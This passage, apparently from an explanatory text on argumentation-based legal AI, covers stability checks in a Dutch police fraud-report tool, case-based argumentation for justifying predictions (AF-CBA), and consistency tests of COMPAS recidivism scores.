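- If they are false, R3 concludes that the parcel will not arrive, and R6 concludes fraud.
- If they are real, R4 concludes that the parcel may still arrive, and R7 concludes that it is not fraud.

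Either answer to the question about the contact details makes the result stable. R1 requires a delivered product, R2 requires missing contact details, and R9 requires a buyer who did not pay, so none of them can apply. The question is therefore relevant, unlike a question about whether the product seems fake.

Stable advice can go out of date because stability covers only answers that add to the program's facts. Every future considered keeps the existing facts, so "the buyer has not waited five days" stays true in all of them, although it may be false by the weekend.

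### Why an exact check is costly

The simplest way to check stability is to test every set of facts that further answers could produce. Smart Choice has 15 facts it can ask about, each true, false or unknown, which gives 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible sets. The developers reduced this to 5,443,200 by specifying that some facts exclude each other. For example, a person who ordered no package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery. Checking millions of sets after each answer would still be slow for a web page.

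Checking whether a conclusion is stable is hard in general, not only for fraud reports. One future in which the conclusion's status changes is enough to prove that it is not stable, but proving that it is stable means ruling out every such future. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem of this kind, and no known method solves it in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). Deciding relevance is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and believed to be harder still, because the program has to find a set of answers after which no further answers make a difference.

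*Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a faster method that works through the rules instead of the possible futures. For each rule and statement, it keeps four yes-or-no labels that record which of the four statuses are still possible. It starts with the facts and works up to the conclusions. For instance, once the buyer says they did not pay, R5 and R6 can never apply, so "fraud" can no longer be accepted. A conclusion is stable when only one status remains possible.

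This method is sound but incomplete. When it finds that a conclusion is stable, it is right, but it can miss some stable conclusions. For example, a rule-by-rule calculation can overlook that two conditions exclude each other, and so treat an argument that needs both as still possible. The program may then ask the user an unnecessary question, but it never stops too early.

Odekerken tested the method on 160,000 sets of facts for the fraud rules. It took 1.7 milliseconds on average, regardless of how many facts were unknown. By 2025, Odekerken and colleagues also had exact algorithms for both stability and relevance that ran fast enough on real police data to be used online. This weakens the original case for approximating, at least for rule sets of this size.

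The program also has to choose which relevant question to ask. The early design by Schraagen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for each question and a large reward for reaching a stable state. For example, it would learn not to ask about a false website when the seller was already known to have given a false location, because that was enough to show deception. The deployed tool first lists the relevant questions, using a method similar to its stability check, and then picks one.

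The Algorithm Register describes the tool as smarter than a simple decision tree because it can explain which legal rules led to a question and why another question is unnecessary. A decision tree could ask the same questions in the same order, but someone would have to work out its branches in advance and revise them whenever a rule changed.

### A rule that fires when nothing arrived

R8 concludes that it is not fraud if the buyer paid and the product does not seem fake. This makes sense when a product has arrived, but the rule does not require that one has. Take the buyer who paid, received nothing and has the seller's contact details, and put R8 back in:

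| Contact details | Does the product seem fake? | Argument for fraud | Argument against fraud | Status of "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes, or not yet answered | R3, then R6 | None | Accepted |
| False | No | R3, then R6 | R8 | Blocked |
| Real | Any answer | None | R4, then R7 | Unsatisfiable |

In the middle row, the seller took the money, gave a false address and sent nothing, yet the program cannot conclude that it was fraud, because the buyer said that a product they never saw does not seem fake. Borg and Bex's own possible explanations for "not fraud" also include two in which the buyer paid, the seller delivered nothing, and the product does not seem fake. In one of these, the seller did not even give contact details.

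R8 also affects which questions the program asks. When the buyer reports that the contact details are false, "fraud" is accepted but not yet stable, because an answer about the product could still block it. The program would therefore have to ask whether the product seems fake, even if the buyer received nothing.

Either of two easy repairs would let the false contact details settle the case. One is to add "the seller delivered" to the conditions of R8. The other is to treat "nothing arrived" and "the product does not seem fake" as facts that exclude each other, as the police already do with unordered packages and fake delivery proofs.

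The police's own rules may not have this flaw, since they differ from the nine, but there is evidence that such mistakes are easy to make. Odekerken reports that rules for fraud were fairly straightforward to write, and that the rules behind counterarguments were harder. When the police added attempted fraud, for example, it was hard to decide whether to still reject a report from a complainant who had not waited long enough. The developers built a display that shows how each added fact changes the conclusions, and they gave the experts sample sets of facts and asked what the outcome should be.

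The small fraud model in Schraagen and colleagues has a different gap. In one example, a seller uses a false address and sends a defective product. The buyer is out when it arrives, and the delivery service leaves a note that the package has gone back to the sender. The model concludes that there was deception but not fraud, because it can infer fraud only if the seller sent nothing, and the note defeats that premise.

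In both examples the program follows its rules correctly, so its arguments explain the result but don't justify it. The arguments still help people find the mistake, because anyone who reads that a product "does not seem fake" in a case where nothing arrived can see which rule to change.

### Choosing questions with decision trees

A system for police data law handles missing information differently. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tells police staff whether they may process or share data under rules such as the Law Enforcement Directive. The program allows exceptions, so a general ban can give way to a permission, but it does not build arguments and attacks.

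The main example is Article 10 of the directive, which covers sensitive data. Such data may be processed only if the processing is strictly necessary, has appropriate safeguards, and meets one of three further conditions: the law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public. One formal rule tests whether the article applies to the situation, and another tests whether the situation meets the article's conditions.

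If no rule is satisfied, the program turns each applicable rule into a decision tree that branches on one condition at a time. A simple version stops at the first unmet condition and prompts the officer about it. An officer who forgot to state that the processing was necessary would add this, run the program again, and only then learn that the three further conditions were also unmet. An improved version continues past each unmet condition, so it can prompt the officer about all of them at once.

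Bouche-Pillon and colleagues' program finds what is missing from a rule, whereas Smart Choice looks for answers that could change the conclusion. Once one rule is satisfied, their program returns a result and asks nothing more, even if a missing fact would make another rule apply. For example, their formalisation of Article 10 includes a default ban on any processing of sensitive data, which gives way only if the conditions for permission are met. Taken literally, this rule would already be satisfied if the officer forgot to state that the processing was necessary. The program would answer "prohibited" without asking about necessity, whereas a stability check would find that the result could still change.

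The program also sends contradictions to an expert, who can decide which rule should prevail. So far Bouche-Pillon and colleagues have tested it only as a proof of concept. They plan to add more rules and run larger experiments on real data.

### Checking web shops with an analyst

Fraud reports often name a web shop, and the police then have to decide whether the shop is fraudulent or just has delivery problems. No legal rule defines a fraudulent web shop, so analysts rely on experience and compare the shop with others they have judged before. The police have fraudulent shops taken offline, and they can put honest ones on a list of trusted shops that Smart Choice uses. An analyst who wrongly puts a shop on that list could affect the advice that the shop's customers get.

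*Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) described a classifier for this task, which the police have since implemented. It collects the shop's web pages, extracts features from them and looks up information elsewhere, for example whether the shop is registered with a company that issues quality hallmarks. Defeasible rules turn these features into factors for or against trusting the shop.

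Suppose the program finds a hallmark logo on the site, but the hallmark company has no record of the shop. Under the system's rules, the logo is then considered fake, which counts against the shop. If an analyst looks at the site and finds no logo, that observation attacks the program's finding. The rule based on the analyst's observation is stronger by design, so the argument that the shop uses a fake hallmark fails.

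The program then compares the shop with past cases. If the shop is at least as bad as one that analysts judged fraudulent, the program advises "fraudulent", and if it is at least as good as one they judged honest, the program advises "honest". If neither applies, the program leaves the shop undecided and the analyst decides. The program stores that decision as a new case, so it can classify more shops over time.

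Odekerken and Bex used a variation of the stability algorithm to suggest checks that could change the program's advice, so that analysts would not rely on it too much. In their sample explanation, a shop seems honest because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid, as with an earlier honest shop. According to the explanation, the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment.

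Analysts can also add factors that the program doesn't know about, which is useful because fraudsters adapt. Odekerken and Bex cite a Dutch project to remove counterfeit shops from the .nl domain, in which the shops' makers changed their methods in response to the first detection system.

There is little published evidence on how well the classifier works. Bex reports an informal evaluation in which it was 90% accurate on fraudulent shops. He does not report how many honest shops it wrongly classed as fraudulent, the error that could cause an honest trader to lose their website. The evaluation found that the tool was useful but that the police would have to change how they work. One comment was "I have to check the website myself anyway".

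## How can past cases be used to argue for a computer's prediction?

The Dutch police's web shop classifier reaches its advice by comparing a new shop with shops that analysts have already judged. Past cases can also support a prediction made by a different program. Suppose a commercial tool rates a defendant as high risk and its maker keeps the method secret, as happened to Eric Loomis. A second program could search past records for a similar defendant who reoffended and cite that case as a reason for the rating.

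*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) introduced a method that uses past cases to argue for a computer's prediction. The method's developers now call it a fortiori case-based argumentation, or AF-CBA. It needs the data that the prediction tool learned from, but no access to the tool's inner workings. Its arguments follow the way lawyers argue about precedents, which AI researchers have modelled since the 1980s.

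### Arguing from precedents

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, generated arguments about US trade secret law. Trade secrets are hard to define exactly, so HYPO described each dispute by its factors, which are facts that tend to favour one side but don't decide the case. For example, the owner of a secret has a stronger case if they took security measures, and a competitor has a stronger case if anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart. HYPO could cite a precedent for one side, respond for the other side by pointing to a difference between the cases or a counterexample, and then reply for the first side.

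CATO, its successor, taught law students to argue in this way. It included knowledge of how factors relate to more general legal concepts, which students could use to play down a difference between cases. Suppose the owner of a secret won a past case against a defendant who had obtained it by deceiving the owner. In the new case, the defendant bribed one of the owner's employees. The defendant's lawyer can point out that nobody deceived the owner this time. The owner's lawyer can answer that deception and bribery are both improper ways to get a secret, so the precedent still applies.

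HYPO and CATO could argue for either side. John Horty's theory of precedential constraint (2004, 2011) identifies when past decisions leave a court no choice. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025) illustrates the theory with bail. A judge granted bail to someone who was unlikely to reoffend and had strong ties to the community, but had no history of appearing for trial. If another defendant differs only in having such a history, the judge should grant them bail too.

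Suppose a court decided for one side when the set X of factors favoured that side and the set Y opposed it. If a new case has the sets X′ and Y′, with X ⊆ X′ and Y′ ⊆ Y, the court must decide for the same side, because that side has at least as much in its favour and no more against it. In 2019 Horty extended the theory to dimensions, such as a person's age, which can take many values. His theory does not settle a new case that is stronger than the precedent in one respect and weaker in another, so lawyers still have to argue about which difference matters more.

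### Starting from a default outcome

In 2016 Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni published a way to turn past cases into a Dung argumentation framework. Each case is a set of features with one of two outcomes, and an extra case with no features has the default outcome. A case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and all of the other's features plus some more, unless a third case with the attacker's outcome has a feature set between theirs.

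Suppose the default is "low risk". One past defendant was young and rated high risk. Another was young, had a steady job and was rated low risk. The first case attacks the default, and the second attacks the first. If a new defendant is young and has a steady job, the default survives, as the fraud argument did in the phone example. If the new defendant is young and has no steady job, the program disregards the second case because it has a feature the new defendant lacks. The first case then defeats the default, and the outcome is "high risk".

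This method inspired AF-CBA, but Prakken and Ratsma found that it discards useful precedents because it does not record which outcome each feature favours. For example, a tool might rate a new defendant with a steady job and one earlier conviction as low risk. A past defendant with a steady job, one earlier conviction and a drug problem was also rated low risk. That case is an excellent precedent, since the new defendant has less against them, but Čyras and colleagues' method leaves it out because the new defendant has no drug problem.

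### Relevant differences and best precedents

Prakken and Ratsma treat a model's training data as a collection of precedents, called the case base. Each record lists a person's values on several dimensions and an outcome, such as whether they reoffended. The notation v ≤ₛ v′ means that the value v′ favours the outcome s at least as much as v does. For example, if more prior offences favour "high risk", then 5 ≤ 6 for that outcome. If youth favours it too, then 30 ≤ 22 for age. For "low risk", both orderings are reversed.

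Experts can supply these orderings, or a program can calculate them. Prakken and Ratsma used the correlation between each feature and the outcome. Increasing a dimension's value can favour only one outcome, so the method cannot represent blood pressure, where very low and very high values may both suggest illness. It also treats dimensions as independent, which would cause errors if, say, a purple colour suggested that a mushroom was edible only when the mushroom was large.

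Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, give the current definitions:

- A precedent with outcome s forces s for a new case if the new case is at least as favourable to s on every dimension.
- The relevant differences between a precedent c and a new case f are the dimensions on which f is not at least as favourable to c's outcome as c was. In symbols, D(c, f) = {d : v(d, c) ≰ₛ v(d, f)}, where s is c's outcome and v(d, c) is c's value on dimension d.
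- A best precedent has the predicted outcome, and no other precedent with that outcome has relevant differences that form a proper subset of its own.

A precedent therefore forces its outcome exactly when D(c, f) is empty. Prakken and Ratsma also require a precedent to be citable, meaning that the new case is at least as favourable to the predicted outcome as the precedent on at least one dimension.

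### The moves of the game

The program takes the model's prediction as given and plays both sides of a game in which a proponent argues for the prediction and an opponent argues against it.

| Move | Player | What the player argues | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Proponent | A best precedent had the predicted outcome | Nothing |
| Worse | Opponent | The new case is weaker than the precedent on certain dimensions | The citation |
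| Compensates | Proponent | The new case's stronger dimensions make up for the weaker ones | Worse |
| Counterexample | Opponent | Another precedent had the opposite outcome | The citation |
| Transformed | Proponent | After compensation, the cited precedent has no relevant differences left | The counterexample |

The opponent cannot use a counterexample if the cited precedent is clearly closer to the new case, meaning that the precedent's relevant differences from the new case are a proper subset of the counterexample's.

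To play Transformed, the program replaces the cited precedent's value with the new case's value on each dimension where the new case is weaker, and keeps the outcome the same. The changed precedent then forces the prediction, so the proponent can argue that the changed precedent outweighs the counterexample.

Nothing attacks Compensates or Transformed, so an exchange has at most a citation, an attack and a reply. If the proponent can answer every attack, it wins and the cited precedent belongs to the grounded extension of the framework. The explanation is the tree of all the attacks and the proponent's replies.

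### One defendant, two winning arguments

Suppose a case base contains only two precedents, and a tool has rated a new defendant who is 30 and has 6 priors. Assume that more priors may compensate for greater age.

| Case | Age | Priors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | 22 | 5 | High risk |
| Precedent 2 | 28 | 6 | Low risk |
| New defendant | 30 | 6 | The tool's prediction |

The new defendant has more priors than the 22-year-old, which favours "high", but is also older, which favours "low". The relevant difference is {age}, so Precedent 1 does not force "high". The new defendant is also older than the 28-year-old and has the same number of priors. Both facts are at least as favourable to "low" as those in Precedent 2, so there are no relevant differences, and Precedent 2 forces "low".

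If the tool predicted "low", the proponent cites the 28-year-old and wins immediately. The opponent cannot play Worse, because the new defendant is not weaker on any dimension. It also cannot cite the 22-year-old as a counterexample, because the empty set is a proper subset of {age}.

If the tool predicted "high", the game takes longer:

1. The proponent cites the 22-year-old, the only precedent rated high risk.
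2. The opponent plays Worse, because the new defendant is 30 and not 22.
3. The proponent plays Compensates, because the new defendant has 6 priors and not 5.
4. The opponent returns to the citation and offers the 28-year-old as a counterexample. The rules allow this because {age} is not a subset of the empty set.
5. The proponent plays Transformed. The 22-year-old with 5 priors becomes a 30-year-old with 5 priors, still rated high risk. The new defendant is the same age and has one more prior, so the rewritten precedent forces "high".

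The opponent has no moves left, and the proponent wins again. But the rewritten precedent contradicts Precedent 2. If a 30-year-old with 5 priors is high risk, a 28-year-old with 6 priors must be high risk too, but the 28-year-old in Precedent 2 was rated low risk. The two original precedents did not conflict, because the 22-year-old was younger and the 28-year-old had more priors.

Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that an argument against a forced outcome is weak, but say the user at least learns from it that the prediction requires an inconsistent case base. Here the user would have to accept that one extra prior outweighs eight years of age, and disregard the 28-year-old. The argument for "low" requires neither. A user who knows only that the proponent won cannot tell these two results apart, so an explanation must also include whether the precedents forced the prediction.

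### Why the method can argue for almost any prediction

The proponent does not need the extra prior. Suppose the new defendant is 30 and has 5 priors, the same number as the 22-year-old. The new case now has no stronger support for "high" that could make up for the greater age. Prakken and Ratsma still let the proponent play Compensates with the empty set, which amounts to saying that the age difference does not matter. The proponent then transforms the precedent as before and wins.

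They allow this move so that the method can argue for whatever the model predicts, a property called explanation completeness. They prove that the proponent can always win if at least one precedent is citable. This condition can fail in a tiny case base. If the new defendant is 30 and has 4 priors, the case for "high" is weaker than the 22-year-old's on both dimensions, so the proponent has no precedent to cite. With thousands of records and a dozen dimensions, the proponent will usually find one.

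*Justification in Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the proponent wins the game with a precedent exactly when the precedent forces the prediction or the program allows the necessary compensation. Counterexamples appear in the game tree but never change who wins, because any compensation that answers Worse also lets the proponent answer every counterexample with Transformed.

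The strength of an argument therefore depends heavily on which compensations the program allows. Prakken and Ratsma deliberately left this open and allowed all of them in their experiments. In one of their sample explanations, a model predicts that a phone company's customer will stay. Compared with the precedent, the customer had been a member for three months less and had spent $21 less in total, which made him less likely to stay. The explanation treats these differences as offset by his being a man, sharing the membership with a partner, paying $7 a month less and using automatic bank transfers. It gives no reason why being a man should make up for a shorter membership.

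### Does this explain the prediction?

AF-CBA does not show how the model reached its prediction. If the tool had rated the 30-year-old high risk because of their postcode, the program would still cite the 22-year-old and refer to priors. Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that such a justification can easily become a rationalization. They say its orderings, compensations and choice of precedents must all reflect the model's real reasons.

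Prakken and Ratsma largely accept this. They write that their method shows how a different, more interpretable model can justify the prediction, and that the explanation may differ completely from how the prediction model works. They think the explanation is useful because it reveals the assumptions a person must accept for the prediction to be right. A user who rejects those assumptions has grounds to criticise the prediction.

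Prakken and Ratsma also respond to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models in the first place. One of her objections to separate explanation models is that they must be worse than the original model, since otherwise nobody would need the original, and could therefore lead users away from correct predictions. Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA makes no predictions of its own and only produces arguments for the model's predictions. They think the only way to find out whether to explain opaque models or replace them is to develop and test both approaches.

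This answers Rudin's point about competing predictions, but because the method can produce arguments for both "high" and "low", it gives no evidence about which is correct. Winning the game justifies a decision only if certain conditions hold, and someone still has to judge whether they do. A defence lawyer could use the method to argue that one prior does not outweigh eight years and that the 28-year-old is the better comparison, but it would not help the lawyer discover that the tool had used a postcode.

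The analogy with courts also has limits. A court's decision binds later courts because the legal system requires it. A record that a 22-year-old with 5 priors reoffended is evidence about similar people, but it does not oblige anyone to expect the same of a 20-year-old with 6. Defenders of case-based explanations, whom van Woerkom cites, reply that people are used to reasoning by analogy and that training examples are real evidence. Both points are fair, but calling a prediction "forced" makes that evidence sound stronger than it is.

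### Giving reasons for a compensation

Peters, Bex and Prakken's later paper, *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (2025), requires the proponent to support each compensation with an argument. The argument has three premises: the new case is weaker on some dimensions, it is stronger on others, and the dimensions on which it is stronger matter more. The data determines whether the first two are true, so any dispute is about the third.

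One example is a model that predicts whether an incident was terrorism. The new incident involved a more sophisticated weapon than the precedent, which counts against terrorism, but had 10 casualties instead of 5. The program may treat casualties as more important than weapons only if there were at least four casualties. Experts can challenge this preference or change the threshold. A second argumentation framework evaluates the arguments about preferences, and the proponent may use one difference to compensate for another only if the argument for doing so belongs to that framework's grounded extension.

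The size of a difference should matter too. Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that the original format for compensations refers only to the new case's values. A rule that 5 priors make up for being 50 would apply whether the person in the precedent was 45 or 20, although a five-year gap may be insignificant and a thirty-year gap is not. They suggest comparing whole cases, so that the rule can depend on both people's ages.

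Experts may not have written down such preferences in a usable form, so Peters and colleagues also derive them from data. They use SHAP scores, which break a model's output down by feature, as in the bank loan example. In the simplest version, from their 2026 paper, φ(d) is the importance of dimension d, and the importance of a set D of dimensions is

Φ(D) = Σ |φ(d)|, summed over the dimensions d in D.

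The program gives a set A priority over a separate set B if (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) / Φ(B) > δ, where Φ measures a set's importance. Peters and colleagues set δ to 2, so A has to be more than three times as important as B.

Suppose age has an importance of 0.2. If priors have an importance of 0.5, the ratio is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 1.5, so priors cannot compensate for age, and the proponent loses the game for "high" unless it can use the empty set. If priors have an importance of 0.7, the ratio is 2.5, and the proponent wins again.

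The scores can come from the model whose prediction the program is defending, which ties the argument more closely to that model. They are a crude guide to compensation, though, because they measure how much a feature matters overall, not how large a difference has to be. If priors have an importance of 0.7, one extra prior would make up for an age difference of eight years or of forty. The more careful version in the 2025 paper first learns rules that divide the cases into groups, then compares importance within each group, so priors might outweigh age for some defendants and not for others. In both versions, as Peters and colleagues note, deriving preferences automatically leaves part of the process opaque.

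Their 2026 paper also tests AF-CBA as the model that makes the prediction. Here the proponent can no longer compensate with the empty set, because there is no existing prediction to defend. The program plays the game for each outcome. If only one outcome wins, the program predicts it. If both win or neither does, it predicts a default outcome, which in their experiments was the more common one in the data.

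This fallback can produce an odd result in the two-precedent example. If priors have an importance of 0.7, both "high" and "low" win. If most defendants were high-risk, the program would predict "high", even though a precedent forces "low" and none forces "high". Peters and colleagues mention other possible defaults, including the presumption of innocence, which would suit a criminal case better. They also argue that a case where neither outcome wins is informative because it shows that the precedents do not support a decision.

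### Choosing between precedents

A large case base can contain many best precedents for the same prediction, so choosing between them is somewhat arbitrary. The original definition contributed to this problem because it compared the precedents' values as well as their dimensions. A precedent that differed from the new case only in priors did not count as better than one that differed in both priors and age, unless the two precedents had the same number of priors. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead select the precedents with the fewest differing dimensions and, among those, the ones with the most identical values. On the three datasets that Prakken and Ratsma had used, this cut the average number of best precedents from between 76 and 106 to between 2 and 6.

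Precedents can also contradict each other, because judges disagree, people who label data make mistakes, and records leave out relevant facts. Suppose the case base also contains a 40-year-old with 2 priors who was rated high risk. The new defendant is younger and has more priors, so this third precedent forces "high", while the 28-year-old still forces "low".

In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) score each precedent by how well the rest of the case base supports it. They count the cases that are at least as favourable to the precedent's outcome as the precedent is. Let nₐ be the number of these that had the same outcome, including the precedent, and n_d the number that had the opposite outcome. The simplest score is nₐ / (nₐ + n_d).

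The 22-year-old and the 28-year-old were both younger than the 40-year-old and had more priors. The 22-year-old was rated high risk, so nₐ is 2 for the 40-year-old. The 28-year-old was rated low risk, so n_d is 1 and the 40-year-old's score is 2/3. The 22-year-old scores 1, since nobody at least as young with at least as many priors was rated low risk. Under the original definition, only the 40-year-old would be a best precedent for "high". Under the new one, the 22-year-old also qualifies, because a precedent with fewer relevant differences displaces another only if its score is at least as high.

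This simple score can be 1 for an obscure precedent that supports only itself. Peters and colleagues therefore also consider the share of the whole case base that supports a precedent, and they prefer a score that combines the two measures. They report that the combined score removed nearly all conflicts of this kind in five inconsistent datasets. The published definition does not fully explain this result. It still allows the program to cite the 40-year-old's case, because that case has no relevant differences and no precedent can have fewer.

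The same paper addresses the problem that a vendor may not share its training data. The program can then use the tool's own earlier predictions as precedents. These may reveal more about how the tool behaves, but they are poor evidence that it is right. If the tool wrongly rates a certain kind of defendant as high risk, its earlier mistakes become precedents for later ones.

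## What happened when these methods were tried on recidivism data?

Researchers have tried case-based argumentation on data from COMPAS, the tool that rated Eric Loomis as high risk. Some checked whether COMPAS scores people consistently, and others used AF-CBA to predict who would reoffend. Neither attempt clearly explained any one person's score, but the consistency check revealed something about COMPAS that most earlier studies had missed.

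### What the COMPAS data contain

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. The tool uses a questionnaire and a criminal record to score a person's risk of missing a court date, of reoffending, and of reoffending violently. Each raw score, such as 0.11, has no unit and can be negative. COMPAS compares it with the scores of a norm group, a sample meant to represent the local population, and converts it to a decile from 1 to 10. A decile of 7 means the raw score is higher than the lowest 60% of the norm group and lower than the highest 30%. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reoffending score looks two years ahead, according to *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023), and supervision agencies take more interest in people with medium and high scores.

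In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 for about 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and alleged that COMPAS discriminated by race. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, describe a consensus that ProPublica's analysis was flawed, but researchers still use the data.

ProPublica got the COMPAS scores through a public records request, but not the defendant profiles behind them, which included details such as drug use, family, friends, work and education. It rebuilt the criminal histories by matching names and dates of birth. The dataset therefore holds all of the tool's risk scores but only some of its inputs. It also records whether each person was booked into jail for a new offence within two years, which was not available to COMPAS when it scored them.

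### Do the scores follow the a fortiori principle?

If one defendant is at least as risky as another in every respect, their score should be at least as high. Horty's theory covers only decisions with two outcomes, so van Woerkom and colleagues extended it to scores. A past case can now set a minimum or a maximum for a new one. They illustrate this with three people, assuming that youth, prior offences and being male all raise the risk:

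| Person | Age | Priors | Sex | Reoffending score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | 30 | 1 | Female | 5 |
| Second precedent | 20 | 4 | Male | 8 |
| New defendant | 25 | 2 | Female | Between 5 and 8 |

The new defendant is younger than the 30-year-old woman and has more priors, so a score below 5 would be inconsistent. She is older than the 20-year-old man, has fewer priors and is female, so a score above 8 would also be inconsistent.

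Van Woerkom and colleagues applied this test to 11,671 records, using age, age at first arrest, sex, number of priors and whether the person had a partner. They tested the three risk scores as raw scores, deciles and low/medium/high labels, and tried three ways of deciding which direction of each input raises the risk. Between 0% and 14% of the records were consistent, and never more than 1% for raw scores.

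These percentages look worse than they are, because a single conflicting record is enough to make another inconsistent. Even a result of 0% does not mean that COMPAS assigns scores at random. If a 60-year-old woman with no priors received a 10 for a reason missing from the data, nearly every younger defendant with a lower score would conflict with her.

It is still surprising, because Equivant says that it calculates the scores with linear equations. Its guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum:

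violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

If one person is at least as risky as another on all five inputs, each term of the first person's sum is at least as large, and so is the total. In his thesis, van Woerkom proves that any model of this general type, including logistic regression, is 100% consistent. A test with all the right inputs could therefore refute Equivant's claim even if the company kept the weights secret.

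The ProPublica data lack the last three inputs, and van Woerkom and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the low figures. Suppose the new defendant in the table received a 4, below her minimum of 5. If the 30-year-old's drug problem were rated 8 out of 10 and hers only 4, she would no longer be at least as risky as the 30-year-old in every respect. The minimum would no longer apply, and her score of 4 would be consistent. Northpointe has said that the reoffending score depends on drug problems.

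The thesis repeats the test with probation data that Cynthia Rudin and colleagues added in 2020, which filled in some of the missing inputs. The raw scores were still 0% consistent. Van Woerkom again attributes this to missing inputs, but considers other explanations. Rudin's group argued that the scores depend nonlinearly on age, which Equivant disputes. Nonlinearity would explain the result only if the score rose with age somewhere, since a score that falls with age along a curve is still consistent. Van Woerkom also suspects that a few outliers, such as people with long records and low scores, cause many of the conflicts. The published data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

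A defendant could still benefit from the test. If the 25-year-old woman received a 9, she could ask what in her file explains why she scored higher than the younger man with more priors, who received an 8. She would need the tool's other inputs to judge the answer.

### The same raw score, two different labels

COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). It bases this mainly on the risk scores, which the dataset includes, so missing inputs should matter much less. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that 84% of the recommendations were consistent with the raw risk scores and 100% with the deciles. These figures assume that a higher risk score supports stricter supervision. When they used a linear regression to set the direction instead, the figure for deciles dropped to 22%, so the test is reliable only if the directions are right.

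The perfect result has a simple explanation. A New York State manual sets out how COMPAS computes the supervision level, and van Woerkom found that the Broward County records match it. A defendant with the manual and their own decile scores could probably check the recommendation by hand, without precedents.

The rise from 84% to 100% was odd, though. Replacing raw scores with deciles makes more people comparable, which creates more chances for conflict, so consistency should stay the same or fall. The cause was pairs like these two men, aged 23 and 31:

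| | Missing court | Reoffending | Violent reoffending | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One man | Raw 21, decile 3 | Raw 0.14, decile 7 | Raw −0.95, decile 9 | 3 |
| The other man | Raw 19, decile 3 | Raw 0.11, decile 8 | Raw −1.21, decile 8 | 4 |

The second man has lower raw scores on all three scales, yet a higher decile for reoffending and a stricter recommendation. In 2024 van Woerkom and colleagues treated this as an error in the dataset and could only guess at its cause. They thought it unlikely that the tool had used different norm groups, since both were men of similar age.

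The 2025 thesis reverses that judgement. Van Woerkom drew a graph that linked any two people whose conversions could not have come from the same norm group, and used an algorithm to sort the people into as few groups as possible. The scores for reoffending and missing court each needed at least three groups, while the violence score needed only one. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, although the algorithm had no information about sex, so COMPAS probably used separate norms for men.

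Under the reconstructed thresholds, a raw reoffending score of 0.11 falls in decile 8 (high risk) for the largest group but in decile 7 (medium risk) for the second largest, which is almost entirely male. The man with 0.11 seems to have had his score converted using the largest group's thresholds, and the man with 0.14 using the second largest group's.

The finding about norm groups would help a defendant more than anything else in these studies. Someone labelled high risk could ask which norm group the tool used and whether another would have changed the label to medium risk. Equivant does not publish the groups, and no explanation built from age and priors would reveal them. The finding also undermines many studies of the dataset, including ProPublica's own, that compare deciles as if they were all on one scale.

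### Reoffending does not follow precedent

AF-CBA cites past defendants for their outcomes, not the scores they received, so Van Woerkom also tested whether actual reoffending follows the a fortiori principle. Only 8% of 5,873 records were consistent.

Two people caused much of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 priors and a felony charge who did not reoffend. If his case counts as a precedent, it "forces" the prediction that about 4,000 people with less against them will not reoffend either. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no priors and a misdemeanour charge who did reoffend. Her case "forces" the prediction that almost 5,000 people with at least as much against them will reoffend. Since there are only 5,873 records, more than 3,000 must fall under both precedents and receive contradictory predictions.

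Van Woerkom comments that reoffending does not respect precedent, because one person's new offence does not lead others to offend. To check this, he kept only age and priors in the data and replaced the real outcomes with a short rule's predictions. The rule predicts reoffending for people under 21, for those aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three priors. The relabelled records were 100% consistent. The principle of precedent suits decisions that someone made by a sensible rule, not records of who was booked into jail again.

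### Using AF-CBA to make the prediction

In 2026, Peters and colleagues tested AF-CBA as a classifier on four datasets, including COMPAS. AF-CBA predicted the more common outcome when both outcomes or neither won the argument game. They compared it with a decision tree and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

They took 7,000 COMPAS records, set aside a fifth, and split the rest into five parts. Each part served once as the test set for a model trained on the other four. The table gives the averages from these five tests. The first row, added for comparison, is calculated from the class sizes. The more common outcome accounts for 65.6% of the records.

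| Method | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the more common outcome | .66 | .40 | 0 |
| Decision tree | .64 | .59 | .18 |
| Random forest | .66 | .61 | .22 |
| AF-CBA, preferences vary by group of cases | .67 | .48 | .15 |
| AF-CBA, same preferences for everyone | .66 | .42 | .07 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. By that measure the better version of AF-CBA narrowly beats both rivals, but a program that ignored the defendant and always predicted the more common outcome would do about as well as any of them. The F1 score here is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, so a method that neglects the rarer outcome does badly. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely predictions and outcomes go together:

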